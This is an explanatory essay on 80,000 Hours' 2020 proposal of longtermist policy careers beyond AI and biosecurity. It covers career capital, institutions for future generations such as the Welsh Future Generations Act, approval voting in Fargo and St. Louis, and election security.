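# Longtermist policy careers outside AI and biosecurity: the 2020 proposal by 80,000 Hours and what followed

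## What 80,000 Hours proposed in 2020

In 2020 the careers charity 80,000 Hours suggested that people who want to improve the long-term future could work in areas of public policy other than AI and biosecurity. The suggestion was a short entry in a longer list of career ideas. It covered five areas, including climate policy and voting reform, and 80,000 Hours said it had not investigated them enough to know which options were best.

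80,000 Hours researches careers with a large social benefit and advises people who want to enter them. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways to do the most good with a given amount of time or money, and to act on them. 80,000 Hours (2025) reports that in 2020 it had the equivalent of 14.7 full-time staff and contractors across all its programmes, and that its website drew about 3.5 million visits.

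The 2020 list is based on longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority. In *Longtermism*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2019) distinguishes this from strong longtermism, the view that it is the single most important priority. Readers of the list also need some familiarity with "priority paths", 80,000 Hours' label for the careers it recommended most highly. The original ten, listed in 80,000 Hours' *These are the world's highest impact career paths*, included AI policy, work on biological risks, expertise on China and quantitative trading to fund donations. The same article describes how to find such careers by picking a few pressing problems, identifying what holds back progress on each, and looking for jobs that relieve the bottleneck.

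### How the list came about

The 2020 ideas went through a lighter process. Arden Koehler posted them on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's discussion site, on 26 June 2020 in *Some promising career ideas beyond 80,000 Hours' priority paths*. Koehler's revised version, *Ideas for high-impact careers beyond our priority paths*, appeared on the charity's website on 3 August 2020.

Six advisers told 80,000 Hours which paths they thought more people in effective altruism should explore, and which they thought were undervalued, including by 80,000 Hours itself. 80,000 Hours presumed that an idea belonged on the list if it came up twice, looked promising for the long-term future and fell outside the priority paths. It then "spent a little time looking into each one" and wrote short notes on those that seemed best.

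Two mentions among six people is a low bar. Meeting it shows that a couple of well-informed people had the same idea, possibly after the same conversations. It doesn't indicate how much good a person could do in the job, how many such jobs exist or how many applicants get one. Koehler was open about these limits, and one reader on the Forum welcomed seeing how 80,000 Hours chose what to look into.

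The same month, Robert Wiblin (2020), who hosts the charity's podcast, explained in *Consider a wider range of jobs, paths and problems* why such a list might help. He thought that many people with longtermist goals had fixed on a handful of organisations that could not employ thousands of them. He worried that some would keep applying for a few posts they were unlikely to get and learn less than they could elsewhere. He credited Koehler with most of the work on the new list and on a companion list of neglected problems, which included voting reform, global governance and the protection of liberal democracy.

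### The policy entry

Koehler singled out policy careers as an example of an idea that 80,000 Hours might later write up as a priority path or fold into an existing one. The entry itself contains five possible areas:

- protecting political systems against "authoritarian backsliding", for instance by making voting more secure;
- promoting international cooperation and peace, which 80,000 Hours thought would also make civilisation more robust;
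- policies to reduce extreme risks from climate change, with no example;
- other "broad interventions", meaning measures that make governments better at handling many future problems, such as approval voting, in which each voter may approve any number of candidates;
- giving the interests of future generations more representation, for example through the Wellbeing of Future Generations bill in the UK parliament.

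Koehler did not rank these items, which are very different kinds of thing. Extreme climate change is a single danger, approval voting is a reform of one procedure, and peace is a goal that diplomats, soldiers, arms inspectors and trade officials might all claim to serve.

The entry also gives little information about where to work. The only institution it mentions is the UK parliament, and only in connection with a bill. For more practical guidance, it links to 80,000 Hours' problem profiles and general article on government careers. The information security entry in the same list is much more detailed, covering possible employers, security clearances and subjects to study at university.

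The policy entry covers a range of work. Researchers work out which proposals make sense, advocates press for a particular one, and implementers put it into practice once a government has adopted it. On voting reform, for example, a political scientist might study how a new ballot changes results, a campaigner might persuade a city to adopt it, and an election official would have to run the count. These roles have different employers and require different talents and degrees of certainty. A researcher can study a proposal without believing in it, but an advocate has already picked one, which is awkward for someone who entered the field because they did not yet know what to aim for.

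80,000 Hours thought it likely that many lines of work in this broad area "could be as impactful as our priority paths". It acknowledged that it had not yet done the research needed to say with confidence which options were strongest or how people should get into them, and it hoped to offer more specific guidance later.

The next entry on the website was about becoming a specialist on Russia, India or another potentially powerful country. It overlapped with the work on international cooperation and extended 80,000 Hours' earlier argument for China specialists, that Western organisations need people who understand powerful states and can cooperate with them. The advice here was more concrete, and included a standard of fluency (good enough to write a newspaper article about longtermism in the language) and a scholarship scheme for US students.

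Discussion on the Forum seems to have improved that entry. The June version covered only Russia and India. A reader commenting on 80,000 Hours' post suggested looking at countries such as Indonesia, which might matter much more by the time people in their twenties were most influential. The August version had the wider title and included advice to think about which countries would be influential in a few decades. The policy entry attracted little discussion and went onto the website almost word for word.

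### Starting before the goal is clear

The case for the policy entry rests on career capital, 80,000 Hours' term for anything that puts a person in a better position to do good later. *Career capital*, a chapter of its current careers guide, lists skills, connections, credentials, character and enough savings to live on for a while. Koehler argued that nobody yet knew the best final aim for policy work outside AI and biosecurity, but that a person could still take a job in a plausibly important area, learn about it, build career capital there, and decide afterwards which policies to pursue.

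This works well where skills carry over. Someone who has spent three years on flood defence legislation knows how to draft a clause, which officials to call and how bills fail in committee, and can use most of that knowledge in another subject. *Which jobs best advance your career?*, a chapter of 80,000 Hours' 2026 guide, similarly tells newcomers that the type of first policy job does not matter much, because they can switch once they have started in policy. The chapter also lists entry routes missing from the 2020 proposal: fellowships, work for a politician, think-tank posts and jobs in government departments. Working for a politician leaves a person less free to move than the other routes, because it ties them to one party.

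However, transferable skill is a weak reason to choose these five areas in particular, because a job in AI policy or pensions would teach much the same skills. *Which jobs put you in the best long-term position?*, part of the 2023 edition of the 80,000 Hours guide, recommends that people who are unsure of their later role lean towards career capital that is useful in many jobs. On that advice alone, an uncertain graduate should join whichever office trains its staff best, whatever its subject.

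The 2020 argument therefore also depends on the premise that time spent in an area improves the later choice. 80,000 Hours' *Our new series on building skills* (2024) makes a related claim, that good options for career capital often involve working directly on a problem one thinks important. That is plausible for knowledge and contacts. But ten years in election security make a person valuable mainly in election security, and every further year makes it harder to change fields. Putting off the choice indefinitely would not solve this, because, as 80,000 Hours accepted in the 2023 chapter, the most impactful jobs often require specialist career capital.

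The person then has to make the later choice. Koehler wanted candidates who would think "rigorously and often" about where they could do most good, and warned that few of their colleagues might share their way of thinking. The entry doesn't suggest when to reassess or what evidence should change someone's mind. People may also stop trying to do good. The 2023 chapter cites informal polls as a sign that the annual risk of this "might be quite high", and the 2026 guide recommends staying in touch with the original aim through conferences, small donations or volunteering.

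*Career capital* uses a rough calculation to show how much the value of training depends on the time available. If a person has five years in which to make a difference, spends one of them training, and is 30% more productive for the other four, they do 4 × 1.3 = 5.2 years' worth of work, compared with 5 without the training. More generally, a delay of *d* years out of a horizon of *T* years increases total output if the productivity boost *b* is greater than *d*/(*T* − *d*). One year out of five requires a boost of more than 25%, while two years out of thirty require only about 7%.

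The gain in the five-year case is so small that a modest risk of drifting away eliminates it. If the training year carries a 10% chance of drifting away and the direct route carries none, the expected result falls to 4.68. This is less of a problem for policy work in a plausibly important area than for pure training, because the person may do some good along the way.

Slow career ladders cause a different problem. An earlier 80,000 Hours review rated the US Foreign Service, the country's diplomatic corps, as having good but limited potential, because rising through the ranks takes about 25 to 30 years. *EAs should consider applying to join U.S. diplomacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues instead that the service is an excellent option even for people who leave after a few years. Koehler's argument applies well to diplomacy if junior officers learn things they can use elsewhere.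 But if ambassadors and their superiors hold most of the influence, a newcomer has to commit to one career for decades, which is the kind of commitment the argument was supposed to postpone.

There also have to be openings. Wiblin counted the posts on 80,000 Hours' job board in June 2020 and found 131 in AI, 66 in biosecurity, 95 in international coordination, 34 in nuclear issues, 11 in institutional decision-making and 37 in other longtermist work. Unless some posts fell under two headings, nearly half were outside AI and biosecurity. There seemed to be plenty of openings in international coordination but few in institutional decision-making, and the count had no separate line for elections or climate. One person ran the board at the time, so the figures are a better guide to what 80,000 Hours had found than to the whole market. A reader replied to Wiblin that it was much easier to find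 material on why to take a career path than on how to do it.

80,000 Hours has changed its view of career capital several times. It once urged people who were unsure about their careers to build flexible career capital, and later emphasised whatever the highest-impact jobs require, according to *Career capital*, a reference entry on the Forum. It revised its recommendations substantially in the 2023 guide, and in 2024 it wrote that many readers were underrating career capital in favour of having an impact right away. In its 2026 guide, it warns against both neglecting career capital and waiting too long. On this advice, people who expect AI to transform the world within five years should be much less willing to accept a delay. Koehler's argument is easier to accept for someone who expects a career of ordinary length in a fairly stable world.

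### What became of the page

80,000 Hours later gave the entry its own page, *Policy careers focused on other pressing global issues*. In August 2026, the page still had nearly the same text, including the career-capital argument, the range from research to implementation, and the five areas. Two examples had changed. "Voting reform" had replaced approval voting, and the page listed two proposals instead of the UK bill: "posterity impact statements", which would set out a law's effects on later generations, and special legislative committees to consider those generations' interests.

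The page was labelled "Sometimes recommended — under-researched" and "Based on a shallow investigation". 80,000 Hours had removed the stated hope of providing more specific guidance and instead wrote that policy work on the problems it currently listed as most pressing would have a particularly high impact. A reading list at the end did link to reviews of specific jobs, including policy-oriented government posts, party politics and work as a congressional staffer.

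By June 2026, 80,000 Hours' *Top career paths* listed more than 20 careers, including other ideas from the 2020 list such as AI hardware, journalism and research management. It left out the general policy page, and readers could reach older reviews only through a link at the bottom. It did include some specific policy jobs, among them congressional staffing, nuclear weapons security and diplomacy. 80,000 Hours' *Diplomacy* gives the "cooperation and peace" area a recognisable occupation, which it lacked in 2020. Writing about jobs one at a time makes the advice easier to follow, but it doesn't settle which of the five areas most deserves the effort.

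80,000 Hours is unlikely to settle that soon, because it has changed its strategy. On 20 March 2025 its chief executive, Niel Bowerman, announced that the charity would concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work (*80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, 2025). The charity reasoned that AGI might arrive soon and that there was still time to influence it before laws and norms settled. The website version originally referred to AGI by 2030. After January 2026 the wording became "within the next decade", and 80,000 Hours said it now put more probability on 2030 to 2035 than on an earlier arrival.

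In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), 80,000 Hours said it would do "little to no investigation" of careers in fields unrelated to AI. It would keep its existing articles online, though perhaps with less promotion, and would raise the bar for listing jobs unrelated to AI. It acknowledged that other areas would be more neglected as a result. The policy page will therefore probably remain "under-researched". Parts of its five areas could still qualify for new work, because 80,000 Hours now judges a topic by how much it would help AI go well. Diplomacy is an obvious candidate, and approval voting is a weaker one.

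One commenter on the Forum version of 80,000 Hours' announcement wanted the AGI work to go ahead under a separate name, arguing that smaller projects could not quickly replace an adviser with thirteen years' experience across many causes. The charity replied that it had considered a separate website and might still build one, but that the main question was how to use its existing staff and site. The announcement also invited others to fill the gap, for example with careers advice on biosecurity or nuclear security, but made no similar suggestion for voting reform or the representation of future generations.

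## Giving future generations a voice in government

The last of the five areas in the 2020 entry was the representation of future generations. People not yet born cannot vote, lobby or give money to a party, although today's laws on energy, land and public debt will affect them. Tyler John and William MacAskill write in their paper *Longtermist Institutional Reform* that elected officials usually look only two to five years ahead, and they propose ways to lengthen those horizons.

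John and MacAskill blame short-termism partly on ignorance. Distant effects are harder to predict, so even a conscientious minister will give them less weight. Motives matter too, because politicians tend to favour their own community and contemporaries over people who will live later. Even well-informed, well-meaning ministers work under rules that reward quick results. Elections favour benefits that voters can see, and official cost estimates often cover only a few years. Governments also have no reliable way to bind their successors, so voters who expect a later government to divert the money have good reason to oppose a tax for a sea wall.

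### Four designs

The mildest of John and MacAskill's proposals is a research office inside government that sets its own agenda. It would publish regular reports on long-term trends and the likely effects of policies, and the legislature might have to reply. The reports would inform ministers and help voters hold those who ignored the findings to account. The US Office of Technology Assessment did similar work for Congress from 1972 until Congress closed it in 1995, producing 750 studies. In a 1990 study, 91% of congressional staff found its reports useful or very useful, and one analysis credits its work on synthetic fuels with helping to save about $60 billion. The synthetic fuels case is better evidence that the office influenced policy, because the staff survey measured satisfaction rather than changed votes.

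Posterity impact statements would put pressure on whoever proposes a law. Like the environmental impact assessments many countries already require, a statement would have to include a plan for reducing any harm. Opponents could use the statement against a bad bill. John and MacAskill call this a "soft" form of liability, because it relies on embarrassment. A "hard" form might make legislators pay an insurance premium to cover the expected damage.

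They also want these assessments to have no end date and not to discount effects merely because they occur later. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a harm 100 years away counts for only about 5% as much as the same harm today (1/1.03¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). But distant effects would still be hard to predict without the discount, and a drafter who wants the bill to pass has an incentive to forecast them optimistically.

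The third design is a futures assembly of between 50 and 250 citizens, chosen by lottery to advise the government on behalf of future generations. They would serve for about two years on a salary like a legislator's. Their advice would not be binding, but John and MacAskill expect a government's reputation to suffer if it ignores a body that resembles the whole population and whose members do not run for election. No government had tried this when they wrote. Their main precedent is Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, which began in 2016, prompted a referendum on the country's abortion ban and shaped its climate plan. Future people could not correct an assembly that misjudged them, as Irish voters could in the abortion referendum.

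The most radical idea is an upper house devoted to future generations. Every law would need its consent. Its members, mostly ordinary citizens selected at random, would pursue measurable long-term targets. Their pensions would depend on how well things had turned out decades later. The members serving at that time might make that judgement, knowing that a later house would judge them in turn. John and MacAskill call this proposal speculative and think it would need a stronger long-term culture than any modern country has.

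### The Welsh Act

In 2015, Wales instead gave public bodies a legal duty and created a commissioner to monitor them. In *The Well-being of Future Generations Act*, a briefing for the Senedd (the Welsh parliament), Minnis (2026) counts 55 bodies under the duty, including the Welsh ministers, local councils and health boards. Each must set objectives that maximise its contribution to seven national goals, including a prosperous, a healthier and a more equal Wales, publish its reasons, and report on progress every year. Throughout, it must take account of five "ways of working": long-term thinking, prevention, integration, collaboration and involving the people affected.

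The commissioner, who serves for seven years, mostly advises and encourages. Under section 20 of the Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015, the commissioner may also review a public body, demand information from it and publish recommendations. Under section 22, the body must take "all reasonable steps" to follow them, unless it is satisfied that it has good reason not to or decides on an alternative. In either case it must publish its reasons. The commissioner cannot overrule a public body, fine it or stop a project.

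### The M4 relief road

The office's best-known dispute was over a plan to build 23 km of motorway south of Newport for about £1.4 billion. The road would have relieved congestion on the M4 but crossed the Gwent Levels, a protected wetland. Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, wrote to the responsible minister with her concerns in June 2016. In her *Proof of evidence* to the public inquiry, she argued that a new road was not in the best interests of future generations and questioned the need for the scheme, its effects and its business case. She also wrote to the inspector about how to apply the Act correctly (Howe, 2017).

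The inspector nevertheless recommended building the road. On 4 June 2019 the first minister, Mark Drakeford, refused permission, and Howe (Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, 2019) welcomed the decision as one that took future generations into account.

Drakeford gave her office less credit in his own account of the decision. Drakeford (2019), in *Various Schemes and Orders in Relation to the M4 Corridor Around Newport*, explained that his cabinet had decided in April not to fund the road because of its cost and the other demands on the capital budget. That was enough to settle the matter, but he added that he would have refused anyway because he gave more weight than the inspector did to the damage to the Gwent Levels. He listed the government's well-being objectives among his considerations, but he discussed the Act itself in only one paragraph, where he concluded that refusing the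 road would not breach it.

Howe was also one objector among many. Gwent Wildlife Trust, Cycling UK and Friends of the Earth opposed the road at the inquiry, and barristers represented environmental objectors for free. The UK Human Rights Blog's *M4 Newport relief road scrapped* (2019), from the chambers of some of those barristers, quotes Drakeford's tribute to local and national campaigners. Howe may have made it easier for him to give priority to the wetland. But the cost alone would have stopped the road, so the case is weak evidence that a commissioner can change a large decision.

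It is better evidence of how much the Act leaves open to interpretation. *M4 decision reveals tensions over Future Generations Act* (Clark, 2019) reported that Howe had called a meeting with the Welsh Government over fundamental differences in how they read the law. The road later returned to the agenda. In October 2026, before a new M4 announcement, her successor, Derek Walker, warned against taking Wales "backwards" (Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, 2026).

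### Ten years of results

In March 2026 the Senedd's Equality and Social Justice Committee published *Fit for the Future?*, the fullest review of the Act so far. It found good practice in places but little change across the system. Public awareness was low, and several witnesses, including Howe, noted that it was hard to prove the Act had caused any particular decision. The Auditor General for Wales reported that the Act was influencing planning and daily work, but some bodies had given it little or no explicit thought.

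The clearest gains are procedural. *Cymru Can The Long View* (2026), from the office of the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, reports that all 13 local partnerships of public services are now working on climate risk assessments, up from half before the office's 2025 report. The office's persistent advice could plausibly have led to this increase, but the figure doesn't show whether the assessments have changed what anyone builds or buys.

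The office's budget, which Welsh ministers set, also limits its work. One witness told the committee that the office had about £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector that spends almost £30 billion. Howe used her section 20 power twice in seven years, and Walker told the committee that new accounting rules prevented him from saving up for section 20 reviews. His office has since listed a third review, *Section 20 Review – Project Ynni* (2026).

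The committee wanted the Senedd to appoint and fund the commissioner directly, and asked the next government to consider letting the commissioner take public bodies to court. It also called for a rapid review of the Act by June 2027. After the May 2026 election, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Senedd for Future Generations* (2026) proposed new long-term mechanisms for the Senedd itself. Walker's office also planned to ask the new government for an updated response to its earlier recommendations by 1 November.

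### Lord Bird's bill

The UK bill that 80,000 Hours gave as its example in 2020 never became law. Lord Bird, an independent member of the House of Lords, introduced it four times as a private member's bill, meaning one that doesn't come from the government.

| Session | How far it got | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Introduced in the Lords in October | The general election intervened |
| 2019–21 | Lords second reading, 13 March 2020 | The pandemic halted progress |
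| 2021–22 | Passed the Lords on 4 February 2022 and reached the Commons four days later | The session ended before the Commons had dealt with it |
| 2022–23 | Lords first reading only | It lapsed with the session |

Big Issue, the magazine that Bird co-founded, blamed the election and the pandemic for the first two failures. On the third attempt, Bird did well in the ballot for debating time, and the Conservative MP Simon Fell introduced a matching bill in the Commons. When the Lords passed Bird's version, the former minister Lord Blunkett said he could see "no reason why the Government would oppose this Bill", according to Parallel Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]* (2022). The Commons second reading was due on 6 May 2022, but Parallel Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL] 2021-22* shows that the bill ran out of time.

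Bird changed the bill's contents between drafts. The UK Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]* (2020) would have created a UK commissioner, required public bodies to publish future generations impact assessments, and made companies consider their effect on national well-being. John and MacAskill, who cite this version as a precedent for posterity impact statements, note that the assessments had to extend at least 25 years ahead. By 2021 the bill's formal summary no longer mentioned the duty on companies. A commission had replaced the single commissioner, and ministers in every department would have had to promote the interests of future generations. Every version kept the impact assessments, but without government support they never came close to taking effect.

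### Other countries, the UN and the EU

Israel and Hungary created offices with stronger powers before Wales created its own. Israel's commissioner, who served from 2001 to 2006, could delay legislation. Two academics told the Senedd committee that this power led to the post's abolition after a single term. Hungary's office was independent from 2008 to 2012, when the country merged it into a general ombudsman's office and left a deputy responsible for future generations. John and MacAskill conclude from these cases that strong institutions of this kind are still too partisan to survive a change of government, and that reformers should start with modest ones.

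Limited powers may help an office survive, but two cases are not enough to establish that as a rule. The Office of Technology Assessment counts against such a rule, since the office had no power over legislation and Congress still abolished it.

International measures have so far relied on persuasion. In September 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a Declaration on Future Generations as an annex to its Pact for the Future. The declaration commits governments to take account of later generations but has no legal force. In December 2024, a new European Commission took office with Glenn Micallef as commissioner for intergenerational fairness, youth, culture and sport.

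### What the jobs are

Wales has created recognisable jobs in representing future generations. The commissioner employs a deputy and a director of implementation and impact, and Audit Wales has a manager for the Act. The Welsh Government has a Sustainable Futures division, where a visiting research fellow scoped an evaluation of the law. Councils employ partnership officers who turn the national goals into local plans. Most of this work is public administration, with a good deal of reporting. Newcomers would learn how health boards and councils make decisions, which is useful career capital, but they would spend much of their time on well-being plans. The association of Welsh councils told the committee that people often ignore these plans.

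The jobs in Westminster were fewer and closer to lobbying. The All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, which students and researchers in Cambridge helped set up, brought together MPs and peers interested in long-term policy. Such groups are informal and cannot make law, so their staff organise meetings, brief members and suggest questions for ministers. Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther founded the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that advises the UK government directly. Its 2021 recommendations focused on extreme risks and covered the government's risk management as well as AI and biosecurity, the two fields that the 2020 entry had set aside.

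That focus has a practical advantage, because an adviser on pandemics can ask a particular department for a particular change. Few people doubt that future generations would prefer to avoid a catastrophe, so the adviser doesn't have to begin by explaining what they need, as an adviser on future generations in general would.

### Objections and replies

Nobody can ask future people what they want, and critics suspect that their advocates will substitute their own politics. The Caerphilly Observer reported that Mick Antoniw, a former Welsh minister and a member of the Senedd committee, called the idea of future generations "nebulous". The M4 dispute partly supports his criticism. The inspector judged the road sustainable on traffic grounds, while Howe considered it a 20th-century solution to a problem that needed new thinking, and both could claim to be looking ahead. John and MacAskill's answer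 is to set concrete targets and let later people judge the results. This would help with pollution or debt, where targets are easy to state, but would help less with weighing a faster commute against a wetland.

The most common complaint about the Welsh system is that its powers are weak. Campaigners told the committee that nobody had successfully used the Act to challenge a public body's decision, and food campaigners cited failed attempts to block fast-food outlets. Defenders, including Howe and several health bodies, replied that the law is meant to change habits, and that officials who fear penalties will concentrate on compliance instead. Howe added that the mere threat of a section 20 review had sometimes produced action. Both sides have a point, but after ten years of mixed results the burden of proof is now on the defenders. The committee's proposal to let the commissioner go to court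 is a reasonable compromise, because a judge would make the final decision rather than the commissioner.

Some critics accept the aim but dislike duties that cover every department. A contribution to *Evaluation of longtermist institutional reform*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests having one agency enforce posterity impact statements. If its rulings were inconsistent or unreasonable, the government could dismiss its head, which it could not do with the courts. But the government could also dismiss a head whose rulings were sound but inconvenient.

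A more basic objection is that these institutions are either unnecessary, because voters who care about the future will elect politicians who do too, or impossible, because voters who don't care will never agree to the reform. But people often support a rule because they know they will be tempted to break it later. Many voters care about their grandchildren's prospects and still respond to a tax cut just before an election. An office they create while thinking about the long term can later remind them and their ministers of what they meant to do.

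## Voting reform, election security, peace and climate policy

An office for future generations tries to represent future people directly, while the other areas in the 2020 entry would help them indirectly, by changing how voters choose a government or reducing a danger that could do lasting damage. Approval voting is the easiest of these to examine because two US cities have used it and detailed results are public.

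### How approval voting works

Under plurality voting, the usual method in the United States, each voter picks one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins. Approval voting lets each voter pick any number of candidates.

Suppose 100 voters are choosing between A, B and C. Forty approve only A. Thirty-five prefer B, and 10 of them also approve C. The other 25 prefer C, and 20 of them also approve B.

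| Method | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 40 | 35 | 25 | A |
| Approval | 40 | 55 | 35 | B |
| Approval, if C's supporters approve only C | 40 | 35 | 35 | A |

Sixty voters prefer someone other than A, but A wins under plurality because they split their votes between B and C. Under approval voting, those who accept both B and C can vote for both, and B wins with majority approval.

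The last row shows how much this depends on strategy. C's supporters may have a good reason not to approve B. If all 35 of B's supporters also approved C, C would beat B by 60 to 55, so each camp is tempted to approve only its own candidate and hope the other camp approves both. If both camps approve only their own, A wins. Only six of C's supporters need to approve B to prevent that, since B would then have 41 approvals.

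*Candidate Incentive Distributions* (2023), a simulation study of voting methods, models strategic voters as approving every candidate they value at least as highly as the result they expect. Take a voter who values C at 10, B at 6 and A at 0. If A and B each have a 50% chance of winning, the expected result is worth 3, so the voter approves B. If B and C each have a 45% chance and A has 10%, the expected result is worth 7.2, so the voter does not approve B. According to the study, research on how much real voters do this was "virtually nonexistent" outside the laboratory.

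### Fargo and St. Louis

Fargo, North Dakota, a city of about 120,000 people, was the first in the US to adopt approval voting. In 2016, two of its city commissioners won with 15% and 16% of the vote, according to MPR News' *Lawmakers scrapped Fargo's novel voting system* (2026). More than 63% of voters backed the change in 2018, and the city used the new method in 2020, 2022 and 2024. St. Louis followed in November 2020, when 68% of voters approved the system, according to Ballotpedia's *St. Louis, Missouri, Proposition D, Approval Voting Initiative (November 2020)*. It uses approval voting in a nonpartisan primary, and the top two candidates go on to a general election. The Center for Election Science reports that 69% of St. Louis voters later chose to keep the system, against the wishes of the city's aldermen.

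The Center for Election Science, a nonprofit that promoted approval voting, supported both campaigns. It had run on $50,000 a year or less before 2017. That December it received $628,600 from Open Philanthropy, a funder financed mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna (Open Philanthropy, *The Center for Election Science — General Support (2017)*), and it then hired its first full-time staff. A second grant of $1.8 million over three years followed (Open Philanthropy, *The Center for Election Science — General Support (2019)*). MacAskill investigated both grants. The Center was still small compared with the groups promoting ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank candidates and the count eliminates the weakest in rounds. Its appeal for donations put those groups' combined 2017 income at nearly $10 million (Center for Election Science, 2019).

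Voters in St Louis and Fargo have tended to approve few candidates. approval.vote's *St Louis, MO Mayor* (2021) shows an average of 1.6 approvals per ballot in a race with four candidates, and its *Fargo, ND Mayor* (2022) shows the same average in a race with eight. In Fargo's 2024 commission race, which filled two seats, voters approved an average of 2.2 candidates, where the old rules would have allowed two votes (approval.vote's *Fargo, ND City Commissioner* (2024)).

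Approval voting can change the winner even when most voters mark only one name, as in the example, where 70 of the 100 voters do so and the average is 1.3 approvals. The real elections were less close. In the St. Louis primary of March 2025, voters averaged 1.4 approvals and 67% marked one name, according to approval.vote's *St. Louis, MO Mayor* (2025). About 14,600 people approved only Cara Spencer, more than the 11,612 who approved the incumbent, Tishaura Jones, at all. With the same candidates and voters, Spencer would have come first under plurality too. She then beat Jones in the general election. In Fargo's 2022 race for mayor, Tim Mahoney's 64.6% approval was twice the runner-up's, so he would probably have won under plurality too.

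In its 2022 special election, Alaska elected Mary Peltola to Congress by ranked-choice voting, although another candidate would have beaten each rival head to head. *Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election* (2023) used the two cities' results to consider this closer contest, and concluded that Peltola would probably have won under approval voting too, because voters seem to approve so few candidates.

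Evidence about other effects is limited. In a poll that the Center for Election Science ran with a polling firm after Fargo's 2020 election, 30% of voters said they had considered more candidates than they normally would. The Center advocates for the reform, and the poll measured voters' impressions. Nobody appears to have published a study of whether the new ballot changed either city government's decisions.

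### North Dakota's ban

Ben Koppelman, a state representative, first tried to ban approval voting in 2023. Governor Doug Burgum vetoed his bill as "an egregious example of state overreach", and the Senate upheld the veto. Koppelman's 2025 bill passed the House 75 to 16 and the Senate 38 to 8. The new governor, Kelly Armstrong, signed it on 16 April, according to the campaign group Reform Fargo. The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1297* (2025) bans approval and ranked-choice voting in elections for any local, state or federal office, and voids conflicting city ordinances.

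Koppelman told MPR News that approval voting favours candidates who "pander to the middle" and hide their real beliefs. Its supporters promote much the same tendency as an advantage. Koppelman also argued that people across the state should have the same right to pick one candidate. Mayor Mahoney said the method had worked for Fargo but that the city accepted the decision.

Fargo returned to plurality voting in June 2026, with five candidates for mayor. Andrew Eggers, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, warned beforehand that someone with little support could win. The local station KFGO reported that Josh Boschee won with nearly 47%, about 20 points ahead of the runner-up. Vote splitting, a risk in crowded races, did no obvious damage in this one.

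The Center for Election Science's board voted to dissolve the organization and pass parts of its work to other groups, according to Independent Political Report's *Approval Voting Group Center for Election Science to End Operations* (2026). Its 2024 budget was around $1.2 million, according to Impala's *Center for Election Science*. Someone who joined the Center in 2020 because of the 80,000 Hours entry would have learned to run campaigns, but would have had to find another employer within about six years.

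The movement has since shifted to California. In June 2026, 61 candidates stood in the state's primary for governor, and the two who advanced had 28% and 24.6% of the vote. California Approves' *Approval Voting Primary Measure Filed with California Attorney General* (2026) describes a proposal to let voters mark several names in primaries for state and congressional office, with the top two still advancing. In *California Initiative for Approval Voting*, Winger (2026) reported in November that the campaign could start collecting the 546,651 signatures it needs. Iowa's governor-elect, Rob Sand, also supports approval voting. Ranked-choice voting remains better established. In *Alaska voters aren't ditching ranked choice voting, top-four primaries*, Lopez (2026) reported in November that Alaskans had rejected a second attempt to repeal it.

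### From a better ballot to a better future

Open Philanthropy hoped that voting reform would attract more qualified candidates, make elections less partisan and eventually improve policy. The Center for Election Science added that a system favouring the middle of the electorate would be more stable, and that its better policies would benefit future people. The evidence for this argument gets weaker at each step.

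The new ballot first has to change who wins, or at least how candidates behave. The example shows that it can change the winner, but the elections in Fargo and St. Louis don't clearly show that it has. There are anecdotes about changes in behaviour. For example, after Fargo's 2022 election, the Center for Election Science relayed a local campaigner's observation that some canvassers had handed out information on more than one candidate.

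For the reform to improve policy, the new winners must also govern better. A commenter on the Center's 2019 appeal doubted that more democratic elections always lead to better decisions, citing independent central banks and appointed judges. The Center replied that if voters don't decide, someone else will, who may not have the public's interests at heart. This is a good defence of elections, but it doesn't show that one kind of ballot produces better policy than another.

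The last step, from better policy now to a better long-term future, is the weakest. Open Philanthropy wrote that other voting methods may better realise a community's preferences, "whatever those may be". If voters prefer cheap fuel today to a stable climate in 2150, a voting method that reflects their preferences more accurately will favour policies that keep fuel cheap.

Supporters can reply that approval voting protects against a candidate who wins with a devoted minority because the opposition is divided, like A in the example, who has 40 firm supporters and no others. Keeping such a candidate out of office could prevent lasting harm even if voters never think about future generations. This reply is persuasive for presidents and governors, who can seriously damage a political system, but not for a city commission.

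The value of the reform then depends on whether it can spread. Ballot campaigns are expensive, and the Center estimated that lobbying state legislators might cost a sixth as much per citizen, allowing for the chance of failure. A single vote in a legislature can change the ballot for a whole state, but it can also undo the reform. North Dakota's legislators abolished approval voting less than seven years after Fargo voted for it. For a longtermist, approval voting is therefore a low-cost bet with a small chance of success, and making a career of it would require a strong personal reason, such as a talent for campaigning.

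### Election security

Election security offers more conventional jobs. The US Election Assistance Commission (EAC) certifies voting equipment, monitors its quality in use and trains election officials. Its main technical result of 2025 was certifying the first voting systems to version 2.0 of the federal guidelines, which its *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists as a milestone. The agency is small, requesting $17 million in its *Fiscal Year 2026 EAC Congressional Budget Justification* (2025), and it planned to reduce staff through automation.

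Huseman (2026), in *Trump fires all commissioners of federal election agency*, reported that President Trump fired the agency's three remaining commissioners in July 2026, leaving it without a quorum months before the midterm elections. In March 2025, Trump had ordered the commission to require proof of citizenship on the national voter registration form. According to ProPublica, the commission had asked for public comments on such a change but had not voted, and the firings allowed Trump to propose more amenable replacements.

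Certified voting machines protect against hackers and faulty software, but they do little against authoritarian backsliding if the pressure comes from the government that oversees the certifiers. Someone mainly worried about backsliding might do better outside the federal government. Verified Voting, a nonprofit, works on audits, paper records and voting equipment, which help people check a result without trusting whoever announced it. States and counties also employ officials to run elections.

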